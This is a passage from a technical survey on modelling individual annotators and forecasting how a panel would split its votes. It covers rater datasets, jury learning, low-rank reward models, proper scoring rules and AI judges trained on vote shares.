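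Extra votes on the same item soon bring smaller gains. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three datasets of emotion labels, with three raters per line of dialogue, to predict one rater's label from the others'. The second vote improved the forecast only 32–38% as much as the first. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on samples from 100 judgements per item about whether one sentence follows from another. About ten raters per item gave most of the available improvement in matching the split of votes, but learning which items were divisive took 20 to 50 raters. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether the money would have been better spent on more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under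 particular assumptions about two-way comparisons, new items can be a better use of a large enough budget than repeat labels.

Developers of rater models must also trade off the number of raters against the number of judgements from each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an upper limit on error across a population of raters. With a fixed number of raters, part of the error remains however many examples each one gives, and for a fixed budget the limit is lowest when every example comes from a new person. But a developer can learn little from a single judgement about how a rater differs from everyone else, so choosing particular people for a panel requires more judgements from each of them.

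The studies that measured the effect of extra raters all reused existing ratings or simulated them. None collected new ratings under two equally expensive designs and compared the resulting models. The arithmetic still supports a mixed design, with a few raters on each of many training items and many raters on each of a smaller set of held-out test items.

### Four datasets that keep raters separate

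| Dataset | Material | Raters | Raters per item | Work per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity data | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 5 | at least 20 comments |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 | median 6 conversations |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | all 350 conversations |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | median 26 conversations |

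The toxicity data are useful for studying how groups differ, because thousands of raters with known backgrounds judged a wide range of comments. But each person rated only twenty comments, which gives limited information about that person's views, and each comment received only five votes, too few to confirm a predicted vote share. All the raters lived in the United States. Kumar and colleagues also included more of the kinds of comment that had divided raters in a pilot, so disagreement is more common in the dataset than it would be for ordinary posts.

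*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the richest participant profiles. People from 75 countries described their values and how an AI should behave, then talked to chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. Researchers can use the dataset to study how a person's choices relate to their stated values, but not to see how a panel would split, because participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else judged the same answers. If two groups give different average ratings, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things. People may also use the scale differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85.

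In DICES-350, by contrast, every rater judged every conversation, so researchers can compare any two raters and see whether the same people dissent each time. With the 104 raters who passed quality checks, the standard error is about 0.05 when 60% of them give the same answer. The dataset is therefore a good test of predicted vote shares, but 350 conversations are few to train on, and the raters judged safety rather than which of two answers they preferred.

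Community Alignment (Zhang et al., 2025) falls between these designs. It has enough judgements per person to model individuals, and enough overlap on some prompts to see disagreement. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. With ten raters, the standard error is still about 0.15 on an item that splits 60/40. The overlap covers only prompts the researchers supplied, so it cannot show how a panel would split on requests that participants wrote themselves.

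### Careless answers and minority views

When a question is repeated to check a rater's consistency, the answers should appear in reverse order the second time. Otherwise someone who always clicks the left-hand answer looks perfectly consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point.

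Consistency also depends on how strongly people feel and how the question is asked. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones for testing. This removes noise, but it also removes close calls and makes people look more decided than they are. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, and their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. They didn't have days to change their minds, so the question format must account for some of the inconsistency.

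Attention checks are fair to dissenters only if the right answer does not depend on anyone's values. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical answers as a check, and raters gave 46 of 48 the top similarity score. Kumar and colleagues asked participants at the end of the survey which word it had used throughout ("toxic"). If they had instead asked whether a certain comment was toxic, and failed anyone who disagreed with them, they would have removed the people whose views a panel is supposed to include. Vague exclusion rules can also remove dissenters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors", and the last category could include unusual opinions.

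### How reliability models misread a minority

Some methods estimate each rater's reliability from the votes themselves, which avoids paying for test questions. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per rater, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_s(r_A − r_B)))

A perfect rater has β = 1. A "spammer" who picks at random has β = 0, and an "adversarial" rater who reverses the true order has β = −1. The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers' scores from the current values of β and estimating β from the current scores. In Shejole and colleagues' experiments, it performed well even when many raters were spammers. But the formula uses the same scores r for every rater, so it can't represent two groups who want different things.

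Suppose seven raters like brief answers and three like detailed ones, and everyone picks the kind they like 90% of the time. If the seven have β = 1, the score gap in favour of brief answers must be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The three pick the brief answer only 10% of the time, and the formula fits that exactly with β = −1. Now add a rater who clicks at random, and another who likes brief answers to factual questions but detailed advice:

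| Rater | Picks the brief answer | Fitted β | Same choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes brief answers | 90% | 1 | 82% |
| Likes detailed answers | 10% | −1 | 82% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Brief facts, detailed advice | 90% on facts, 10% on advice | 0 | 82% |

The model labels the three consistent dissenters adversarial and gives them a negative β, so each of their votes for a detailed answer counts as evidence for the brief one. Used as a forecast, the scores would predict that 90% of votes go to brief answers. The true figure among the original ten raters is 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The rater with different tastes for facts and advice gets the same β as the random clicker and has no influence.

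The votes alone are also not enough to identify which side is adversarial, because reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model therefore needs an outside assumption, such as that most raters are reliable. This assumption is reasonable when a question has one right answer, but for matters of taste it makes the majority right by definition.

Repeating questions would identify the random clicker in the table, but it would not distinguish the three dissenters from someone who had misread the instructions and chose the worse answer each time, since all of them would answer consistently. A question with an obvious answer can distinguish them, and so can a written reason, which raters in Community Alignment gave for 44% of their comparisons.

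## Modelling each rater and filling the panel from the models

A rater model learns how a particular person responds to different kinds of item, so it can capture the varied tastes that a single reliability number misses. A developer with a model of every rater in a dataset can fill a panel by picking raters who fit its seats and combining their predicted judgements.

### Jury learning step by step

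Gordon and colleagues built their 2022 jury learning system like a film recommendation service, which predicts a viewer's rating from that viewer's past ratings and those of similar viewers. A film service usually knows how some people rated the film already. Nobody has rated a new comment, so the system has to work from its text. It predicts one person's toxicity rating as follows:

1. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
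2. The system looks up a vector of 32 numbers for the rater. These start out random, and training adjusts them until they help to predict that person's ratings.
3. It looks up more vectors for the rater's groups, such as their race, gender and political affiliation. All members of a group share its vector, so all their ratings shape it.
4. A Deep & Cross Network, a design borrowed from recommender systems, joins the vectors end to end. One part of the network multiplies features together, and another passes them through ordinary neural-network layers.
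5. The network outputs a predicted rating from 0 to 4.

The multiplication makes the prediction depend on the rater and the comment together, so the model can learn how each rater reacts to particular kinds of comment. Suppose one rater gives sexist jokes a 3 and swearing a 1, and another does the reverse. Both average 2, so adjusting for each rater's strictness would not distinguish them.

Training penalises the squared difference between each predicted rating and the real one. Gordon and colleagues trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet, because models of its type soon start to memorise their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

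The system predicts how each rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. It then fills the panel 100 times, as described earlier, and reports the median of the panels' average ratings.

Later work has replaced most of these components. Researchers now use larger language models instead of BERTweet, and the best system in a 2025 competition put a rater's past judgements into a prompt instead of learning a vector for that person. Newer reward models for comparing chatbot answers describe each person with a few weights. Researchers still follow the overall plan of predicting the judgements of identified people and then building the panel from those predictions.

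### What group membership adds

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training:

| Information given to the model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and the rater's identity | 0.61 |

The last two models differ only in whether they are given the rater's identity, so the drop from 0.81 to 0.61 measures how much that information helps. The drop from 0.90 to 0.81 is harder to interpret, because the comment-only model had a different design and was trained on pooled labels. Even if group information explains that whole drop, it accounts for less than a third of the total improvement.

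This test did not include a model that was given raters' identities but not their groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Its five datasets contain judgements from 2,614 US raters, such as how polite an email is or how offensive a comment is. Some versions of the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education before the text, some received an arbitrary identification number, and some received both.

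When the test raters had also appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions, and identification numbers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone. When the test raters were new, neither helped noticeably. An arbitrary number can't help predict a new rater's judgements, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

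Orlikowski and colleagues found the likely reason by separating raters with a unique combination of characteristics from those with a common one. Demographics improved predictions most for the unique raters and gave no consistent gain for the others. The model was apparently using descriptions such as "Asian, 60 to 64 years old, a man, a graduate degree" to identify individual raters. The same may have happened in jury learning's group-only model, since its data recorded seven characteristics per rater and its test raters had appeared in training. If so, 0.81 overstates what group membership would reveal about a rater who was not in the training data.

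Individual modelling did make errors more even across groups:

| Raters | Error, comment only | Error, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The comment-only model's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, and jury learning cut that difference to 5%. This matters most for panels whose makeup differs from the dataset's. For jurors chosen to fit the panels moderators had designed, the comment-only model's error rose to 1.05, while jury learning's was 0.62, almost the same as for everyone else.

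### Separate outputs and shared vectors

Davani and colleagues had already tried a simpler way to model individuals. In their network, all raters share one text encoder, BERT, and each rater has a separate output layer. The training error for a post is computed only from the raters who labelled it, so raters need not label every post. Every label trains the shared encoder, but each output layer is trained only on its own rater's labels. On seven yes-or-no tasks, a majority vote over all the outputs predicted the raters' majority label as well as or better than a standard classifier.

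Their data suited this design. One dataset had 18 raters who averaged about 4,800 labels each, and the other had 82 raters. BERT represents a post with 768 numbers, so an output layer that scores "yes" and "no" has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 adjustable values. A few thousand labels can train these values reasonably well, but most people in the toxicity data gave only about 20 ratings, which is too few.

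*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) showed the consequences on three datasets of offensive or ironic posts. The researchers scored predictions for individual raters with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and here runs from 0 to 100. On tweets about politics and the pandemic, a model trained on majority labels scored 66.8, while a model with separate outputs for each rater scored 61.9. Separate outputs also did worse at the rater level on the other two datasets, although they beat the majority-label model on a global score for all three. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation that the outputs for people with few labels were badly undertrained.

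The paper's own method gives each rater a vector, adds it to the text's vector, and feeds the sum into one output layer that all raters share. Training penalises large rater vectors and pulls together the vectors of raters who gave the same text the same label. The method scored 69.7 on the tweets. The gain on ironic posts was about one point, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

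Addition has a drawback, though. If the output layer has weights v, the score for text vector t and rater vector a is

v · (t + a) = v · t + v · a

The last term is the same for every text, so the rater's vector can make that person's predicted ratings stricter or more lenient overall. It can't represent someone who objects to sexist jokes but tolerates swearing. The method still beat its rivals, which suggests that much of what a model can learn about a rater who has given few ratings is how strict they are.

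*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by adding the rater's vector before the language model processes the text, so that the model's later layers can combine the two. It also gives each rater a second vector, the average of the vectors for the labels that person has given. These additions made the models less than 1% larger and improved results on six of eight datasets. On four datasets with more than 50 raters, the gains were between 4% and 17%. A developer could calculate the averaged vector for a newcomer once that person had labelled a few items. But it records only how often the person uses each label, so two people who each call a tenth of the comments toxic would get the same vector even if they chose different comments.

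### Predictions from a questionnaire

A developer may want to include people on the panel who have never labelled anything. Fleisig and colleagues replaced the rater's vector with ordinary sentences about the person's demographics, online habits and opinions, such as that the rater uses web forums and thinks toxic comments are frequently a problem. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, predicts the rating from this description followed by the comment. Using the full description reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.69, as described earlier.

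Adding an identification number raised the error again, to 0.74. Deng and colleagues also found that writing the number into the text made predictions worse, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues found it was the most useful information. The amount of data per rater doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because the number also made predictions worse on a dataset where Deng and colleagues had over 2,000 labels from the average rater. The choice of language model is a more likely reason. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, may be better at linking an arbitrary number to a person's habits than the version of RoBERTa that Fleisig and colleagues used, which has 123 million.

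Few raters shared the same full description, so the model could have used the descriptions to identify individuals. One result suggests that the answers are also informative in themselves. A version given only a person's race, which social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem had an error of 0.79. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of those answers, so this version could rarely have singled anyone out.

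The size of that improvement is uncertain, however. Adding the rater's gender to the comment raised the model's error from 0.88 to 1.0, so differences of about 0.1 between these models may partly reflect random variation in training. The study also split its data by comment, not by rater, so it doesn't show how well a questionnaire predicts the judgements of raters the model wasn't trained on.

Fleisig and colleagues also automated the choice of raters. A second model predicts which groups a comment targets, and the system then predicts the ratings of raters who belong to those groups. The predicted groups exactly matched a human's list for 58 of 100 comments. For raters in the predicted groups, the full description cut the error from 0.89 to 0.73.

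### Past judgements in the prompt

Recent language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt without further training, so a developer can show a model some of a rater's past judgements and ask how that person would judge the next item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition *Learning with Disagreements*, in which teams predicted individual raters' labels on four datasets. The two top-ranked systems both prompted a language model with examples of each rater's past judgements.

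| Task | Raters | Error from always guessing the most common label | Error of Opt-ICL, the overall winner | Lowest error of any other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| How sarcastic is a reply? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

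The errors for irony and inference are the fraction of labels that are wrong. The other two errors are average distances as a fraction of the rating scale, so 0.156 for sarcasm means about 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 6.

On the irony task, Opt-ICL was the only system that did significantly better than guessing the most common label, although each rater had supplied about 120 training labels. Across all four tasks, this baseline ranked fifth, ahead of several purpose-built systems. A fine-tuned BERT model won both tasks that had only four raters, each of whom had labelled nearly every item.

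Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, started with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They trained it on more than 40 datasets in which people or outcomes vary, then on the competition's own data. For each prediction, they filled the prompt with as many of the rater's past labels as would fit, which was about 16 for irony and about 30 for the other tasks. They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

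| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 |
| No training on the competition's data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 |

Including a rater's past labels in the prompt helped even when the model could have relied on memory. On the same-meaning task, the prompt identified each rater and the model had already trained on that person's labels, but its error still almost doubled when the prompt contained only one example. Demographics made almost no difference, as Orlikowski and colleagues would have predicted. The effect of demographics was less consistent among the competition's fine-tuned models, and one team found that nationality and ethnicity helped.

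The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), used ten of each rater's past labels as examples. Its results were more consistent when the examples covered the different labels a rater had used than when they were random or resembled the new item.

Prompting can be slow for large panels. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one processor to predict 18,693 irony labels, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that rate, a twelve-person panel takes 54 seconds per item, and 100 panels of different people would take an hour and a half for one item. Sorensen and Choi had not optimised the system for speed, and storing the processed part of each rater's prompt would make it faster. Jury learning encodes each comment once and then runs a small network for each person.

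In principle, this approach can handle a new rater without retraining if the prompt includes some of that rater's labels. The competition did not test this, because every rater in its test data had also appeared in the training data.

### Low-rank reward models

An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score for everybody. A low-rank reward model gives it a few scores, each from a different shared reward function, and weights them differently for each person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person i's reward for answer y to prompt x as

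r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + w_i2 R_2(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

Here R_1 to R_B are the B shared rewards, and the w's are the person's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the person prefers one to the other. A large table is "low-rank" if a few underlying factors can reproduce it. In this case, the table contains every person's score for every answer.

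Suppose there are two shared rewards, one that favours brevity and one that favours detail. A short answer A scores 2.0 on brevity and 0.4 on detail, while a long answer B scores 0.5 and 1.4. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2,

reward for A = 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.68

reward for B = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.68

The gap is 1.00, so the rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. Other weights lead to different votes:

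| Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Reward gap, A minus B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.75 | 0.32 |

In practice, the developer fits the shared rewards and everyone's weights together, by finding the values that best explain all the recorded choices. The resulting rewards may not have a clear meaning like "brevity". To add a person, the developer keeps the shared rewards fixed and fits only that person's weights.

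Bose and colleagues tested this on the PRISM conversations. They trained on 643 people, then fitted weights for another 643 using fewer than four comparisons each on average. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | People in training | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL, in which a network turns a person's choices into a vector | 64.6 | 58.2 |
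| PAL, which places each person among a few typical "ideal points" | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 |

A gain of ten percentage points from four comparisons per person is surprisingly large. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new person, LoRe's lead over a single reward was only 6.2 points, and it shrank to 2.4 when both methods had more training data. No method could reach 100%, because people are inconsistent. If they depart from their usual preference one time in five, as in the earlier example, even a perfect rater model would be right only 80% of the time.

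In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) turns these reward models into a panel. Each member's model ranks several candidate answers from a chatbot, and a voting rule picks the winner. As public values change, the developer recruits new people, asks each a few of the original questions and fits their weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. Freedman tested the full system on simulated raters with values meant to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so the trial shows that the procedure runs but not that it tracks real people.

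### Raters with few labels

The methods differ in what they need before a new person can take a seat:

| Method | What the new rater supplies | What the developer does | If labels are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | Hundreds of labels or more | Trains a new output layer | The output is unreliable |
| Rater vectors | Some labels | Fits a new vector | Predictions lean on groups and similar raters |
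| Questionnaire | Answers to the questions | Nothing more | People with the same answers get the same predictions |
| Past labels in a prompt | Ten or more labels | Adds them to the prompt | Predictions are less accurate |
| Low-rank rewards | Perhaps four to fifty comparisons | Fits a few weights | Weights can swing to an extreme |

The last entry follows from how the weights are fitted. If a new rater has made only one comparison, and chose the long answer B in the example above, the best-fitting weights are 0 on brevity and 1 on detail. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 limits the error, since the model still gives this person a 27% chance of choosing A.

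Other methods handle sparse data by pulling a person towards the average. Suppose a model adds an adjustment b to its usual prediction for a rater whose n ratings differ from that prediction by d_1 to d_n. A common approach chooses b to minimise

(d_1 − b)² + … + (d_n − b)² + k b²

where k sets how strongly the model resists large adjustments. The solution is

b = n / (n + k) × (average of the d's)

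If k is 10 and a rater scores comments 2 points higher than predicted, the adjustment is 1.33 after twenty ratings, 0.67 after five and 0.18 after one. Adjusting less when there are few ratings usually improves the predictions, because large differences in a handful of ratings are often due to chance. But a rater who really is 2 points stricter and has rated only five comments will appear on the predicted panel as only slightly stricter than average.

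### How borrowing can erase unusual views

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Collecting enough data on every combination of identities is often infeasible, so their system has to borrow information from similar raters, and borrowing too much can erase the views of people who resemble nobody else. Resampling the panel doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about everyone who could fill a given seat. If a developer seats twelve people with a rare view and the model pulls all of them towards the average, the errors don't cancel out.

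LoRe, a low-rank reward model, never uses negative weights, so if one answer scores higher than another on every shared reward, LoRe always predicts that each person is more likely to choose it. The model therefore cannot represent someone who reliably prefers the other answer. Freedman allows negative weights, so a quality that raises an answer's score for some raters can lower it for others.

Negative weights still don't help when the shared rewards leave out something a rater cares about. Suppose two answers are equal on brevity and detail, but only one mentions faith. The reward gap is zero whatever the weights, so the model will predict a 50% chance that a devout rater prefers either answer, no matter how many comparisons that person supplies. Adding shared rewards could fix this if enough people in the original data cared about faith for the model to learn the pattern in training. Freedman's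 method of keeping the shared rewards fixed for later generations has the same weakness, since new weights cannot represent a disagreement that the first raters never had.

A low average error can hide such failures. If a model's error were 0.55 for 95% of raters and 1.75 for the other 5%, the average would be 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 1.75 = 0.61, the same as jury learning's. Errors by demographic group would show whether the model predicts Black raters poorly in general, but could miss a failure on the few who disagree with most other Black raters. A developer can look for such failures by ranking raters by how far their judgements are from the average and checking the model's errors on those furthest from it. That requires many held-out labels per rater, and jury learning's test had only about two.

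## Predicting the split of votes directly

A developer who only needs to know how a population would divide can train a single model to predict the vote share for each item, without modelling individual raters. Training compares the predicted share with the votes people cast. The data don't have to include rater identifiers or background information, so this works even if nobody labelled more than one item. It also takes only one prediction per item, instead of one for each person who would judge it.

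### Scoring a forecast against votes

A vote is either for A or for B, so a forecast of 0.7 never matches any single vote. The training penalty must still make 0.7 the best output when 70% of people prefer A. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and an outcome. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that a rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best expected score.

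The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the vote, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Lower is better. If 70% prefer A,

expected loss from reporting 0.7 = 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

expected loss from reporting 1 = 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

More generally, if the true share is q, the expected loss from reporting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same whatever the model reports, so the only way to reduce the loss is to move p towards q.

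Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute gap instead of its square, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would learn to output the majority's choice. The logarithmic score, which is minus the log of the probability given to the actual vote, is strictly proper but penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.7 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, and the expected logarithmic score from 0.61 to 1.39.

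### Training an AI judge on votes

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project by Google and several other institutions, applied these rules to AI judges that compare two chatbot answers. The researchers trained their judge to write down the probability that answer B is better, instead of naming a winner as such judges normally do. They tried two ways of allocating the votes, each totalling 50,000.

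The first method was supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. If seven of the ten votes went to B, the judge learned to write "0.70". The loss depends only on how likely the judge was to produce that exact text, so favoring 0.60 over 0.10 doesn't reduce the loss, even though 0.60 is closer to 0.70.

The second was reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The judge made 32 attempts at each prompt. An attempt that stated probability p of a vote for B scored 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. An attempt with no readable number scored 0. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the vote went to B, an answer of 0.7 scored 0.91 and an answer of 0.99 scored almost 1. If it went to A, they scored 0.51 and 0.02. Over many similar prompts that split 70/30 in favour of B, the averages are 0.79 and 0.71,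 so the moderate answer scores higher. But with only one vote per prompt, the judge can learn this only by generalising across prompts.

The main test used 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Mean squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, then state a probability | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 78.9% |
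| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 80.7% |
| Supervised training | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 85.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87.1% |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error, 0.0764. The square root of this is 0.28, so a typical forecast was still 28 percentage points away from the observed share. Chance variation in ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error.

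Training also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped A and B, the Brier-trained judge kept the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the prompted judge.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling came second on squared error, and it needs no retraining. The developer reads off the scores that the model gives to "A" and "B" and divides the gap s between them by a single number T, the temperature:

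P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

With T = 2, a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of held-out labels and then uses it for every item. This never changes which answer is ahead, and it can't separate a divisive item from a clear one if the model's original gap was the same for both. It still cut Gemma's squared error from 0.1162 to 0.0839, which is about four-fifths of the improvement that the Brier reward achieved over the same raw scores.

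Temperature scaling also had a slightly lower calibration error than the Brier-trained judge, 0.0827 against 0.0879. But Li and colleagues measured calibration against the majority's choice, so this is weaker evidence than it appears, and squared error is the better measure for anyone who wants vote shares. Suppose every item in a group splits 7–3 for B. A judge that reports 0.7 for B on each item has the vote share exactly right, but because it also picks the majority's choice every time, its 70% confidence is compared with 100% accuracy, giving an error of 0.3. It would get a perfect score if it reported 1 for each item instead. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a 60/40 split in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

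The choice of labels also matters when fitting T. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested small language models on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. The temperature that best matched the human vote shares was roughly two to three and a half times the one that best matched single labels, so a developer who fits T to majority labels will get forecasts that are too confident. The size of the effect is uncertain because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items and because ChaosNLI's items are unusually ambiguous.

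### One vote each on many items

The judge trained on 50,000 single votes beat the one trained on 5,000 sets of ten. The two differed in training method as well as data, so Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. It did better than the untrained model but worse than the one trained on single votes, which suggests that a large part of the advantage came from the variety of prompts.

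*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) helps explain why one vote per item is enough. On average, training on one randomly chosen vote pushes the model in the same direction as training on the full vote share. Using single votes adds noise when voters disagree, and more disagreement means more noise, but this largely averages out over many prompts. Extra votes on familiar prompts teach the model nothing about kinds of prompt it has never seen. Kohli's finding that repeat votes help is compatible with this because it came from a fixed set of items.

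### Votes from a language model

Li and colleagues got all the votes in the table from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair in the role of a randomly chosen persona. Six personas were specialists, such as a safety advocate and a "concision champion". The seventh was an everyday user, who had four times the weight of each specialist and so cast about 40% of the votes. The errors therefore measure how well a smaller model imitates the spread of a larger model's votes. They don't measure agreement with human vote shares, and personas may not disagree in the way people do.

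Even on these simulated votes, the trained judges could be far too confident. Seven of ten votes favoured one of two descriptions of a sea anemone, and Qwen trained with the Brier reward gave that description a probability of 0.99. Under a proper scoring rule, an answer of 0.7 would score best on average, but a model may not learn to give it.

The researchers ran two tests on human judgements. One used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 answer pairs, each judged by three people. Gemma trained with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73.2% of the pairs, against a published figure of 66.5% for GPT-4. Its F1 score, which here gives equal weight to wins, losses and ties, was only slightly higher than GPT-4's (0.622 against 0.618). The test uses only the majority's choice, so it measures how well a model predicts verdicts, not vote shares.

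The other test did involve a proportion. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, preferred one version of Gemma to another 43.4% of the time over 900 prompts. The closest fine-tuned judge predicted 36.6%. This figure is an average over all the prompts, so errors on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

### Predicting how people split

Other studies have trained and tested models on human votes. Ni and colleagues asked language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what proportion of raters would apply a label. They compared the answers with those of two much smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of human vote shares. On random samples, one of the smaller models, DeBERTa-V3, had a lower average error than the best prompted model for hate speech (0.115 against 0.135) and for all three emotion labels. Its error was higher on HelpSteer2's chatbot comparisons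 (0.272 against 0.230).

The researchers also tested contested items, where the minority held between a third and a half of the votes. On HelpSteer2, the better fine-tuned model had an error of 0.094 on these items, compared with 0.180 for the best prompted model. But always guessing 0.5 would also give a low error, since it would be off by 0.1 on a 3–2 split and never by more than 0.17. On the random HelpSteer2 sample, the same fine-tuned model had almost no ability to tell which items were divisive (a correlation of 0.003). It probably did well on the contested items by predicting a nearly even split for everything.

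In 98% of comparisons on contested items, asking a model what proportion of raters would choose a label was more accurate than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons on these items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models' answers usually relied on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may give different results.

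Polling several different models has a similar weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine AI judges with ChaosNLI's 100 human votes per item. To match the human split, 19% of the judges' votes would have had to change on the least contested third of items, and 35% on the most contested third. Some mismatch would be expected even with nine human judges, because nine votes are a small sample.

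Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Human-Residual Steering*, using 14 sets of human ratings of things like the fluency of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. Most of these ratings are on an ordered scale, so they trained with the ranked probability score. This score adds up, over every point on the scale, the squared error in the predicted chance of a rating at or below that point. If a rater gives a 5 out of 5, the penalty is 1 for predicting a 4 with certainty and 4 for predicting a 1 with certainty. Training with this score instead of one that ignores order improved predictions on all 11 ordered sets.

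The table gives the average distance between predicted and observed ratings for Qwen-2.5-7B, where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.83 means no overlap:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
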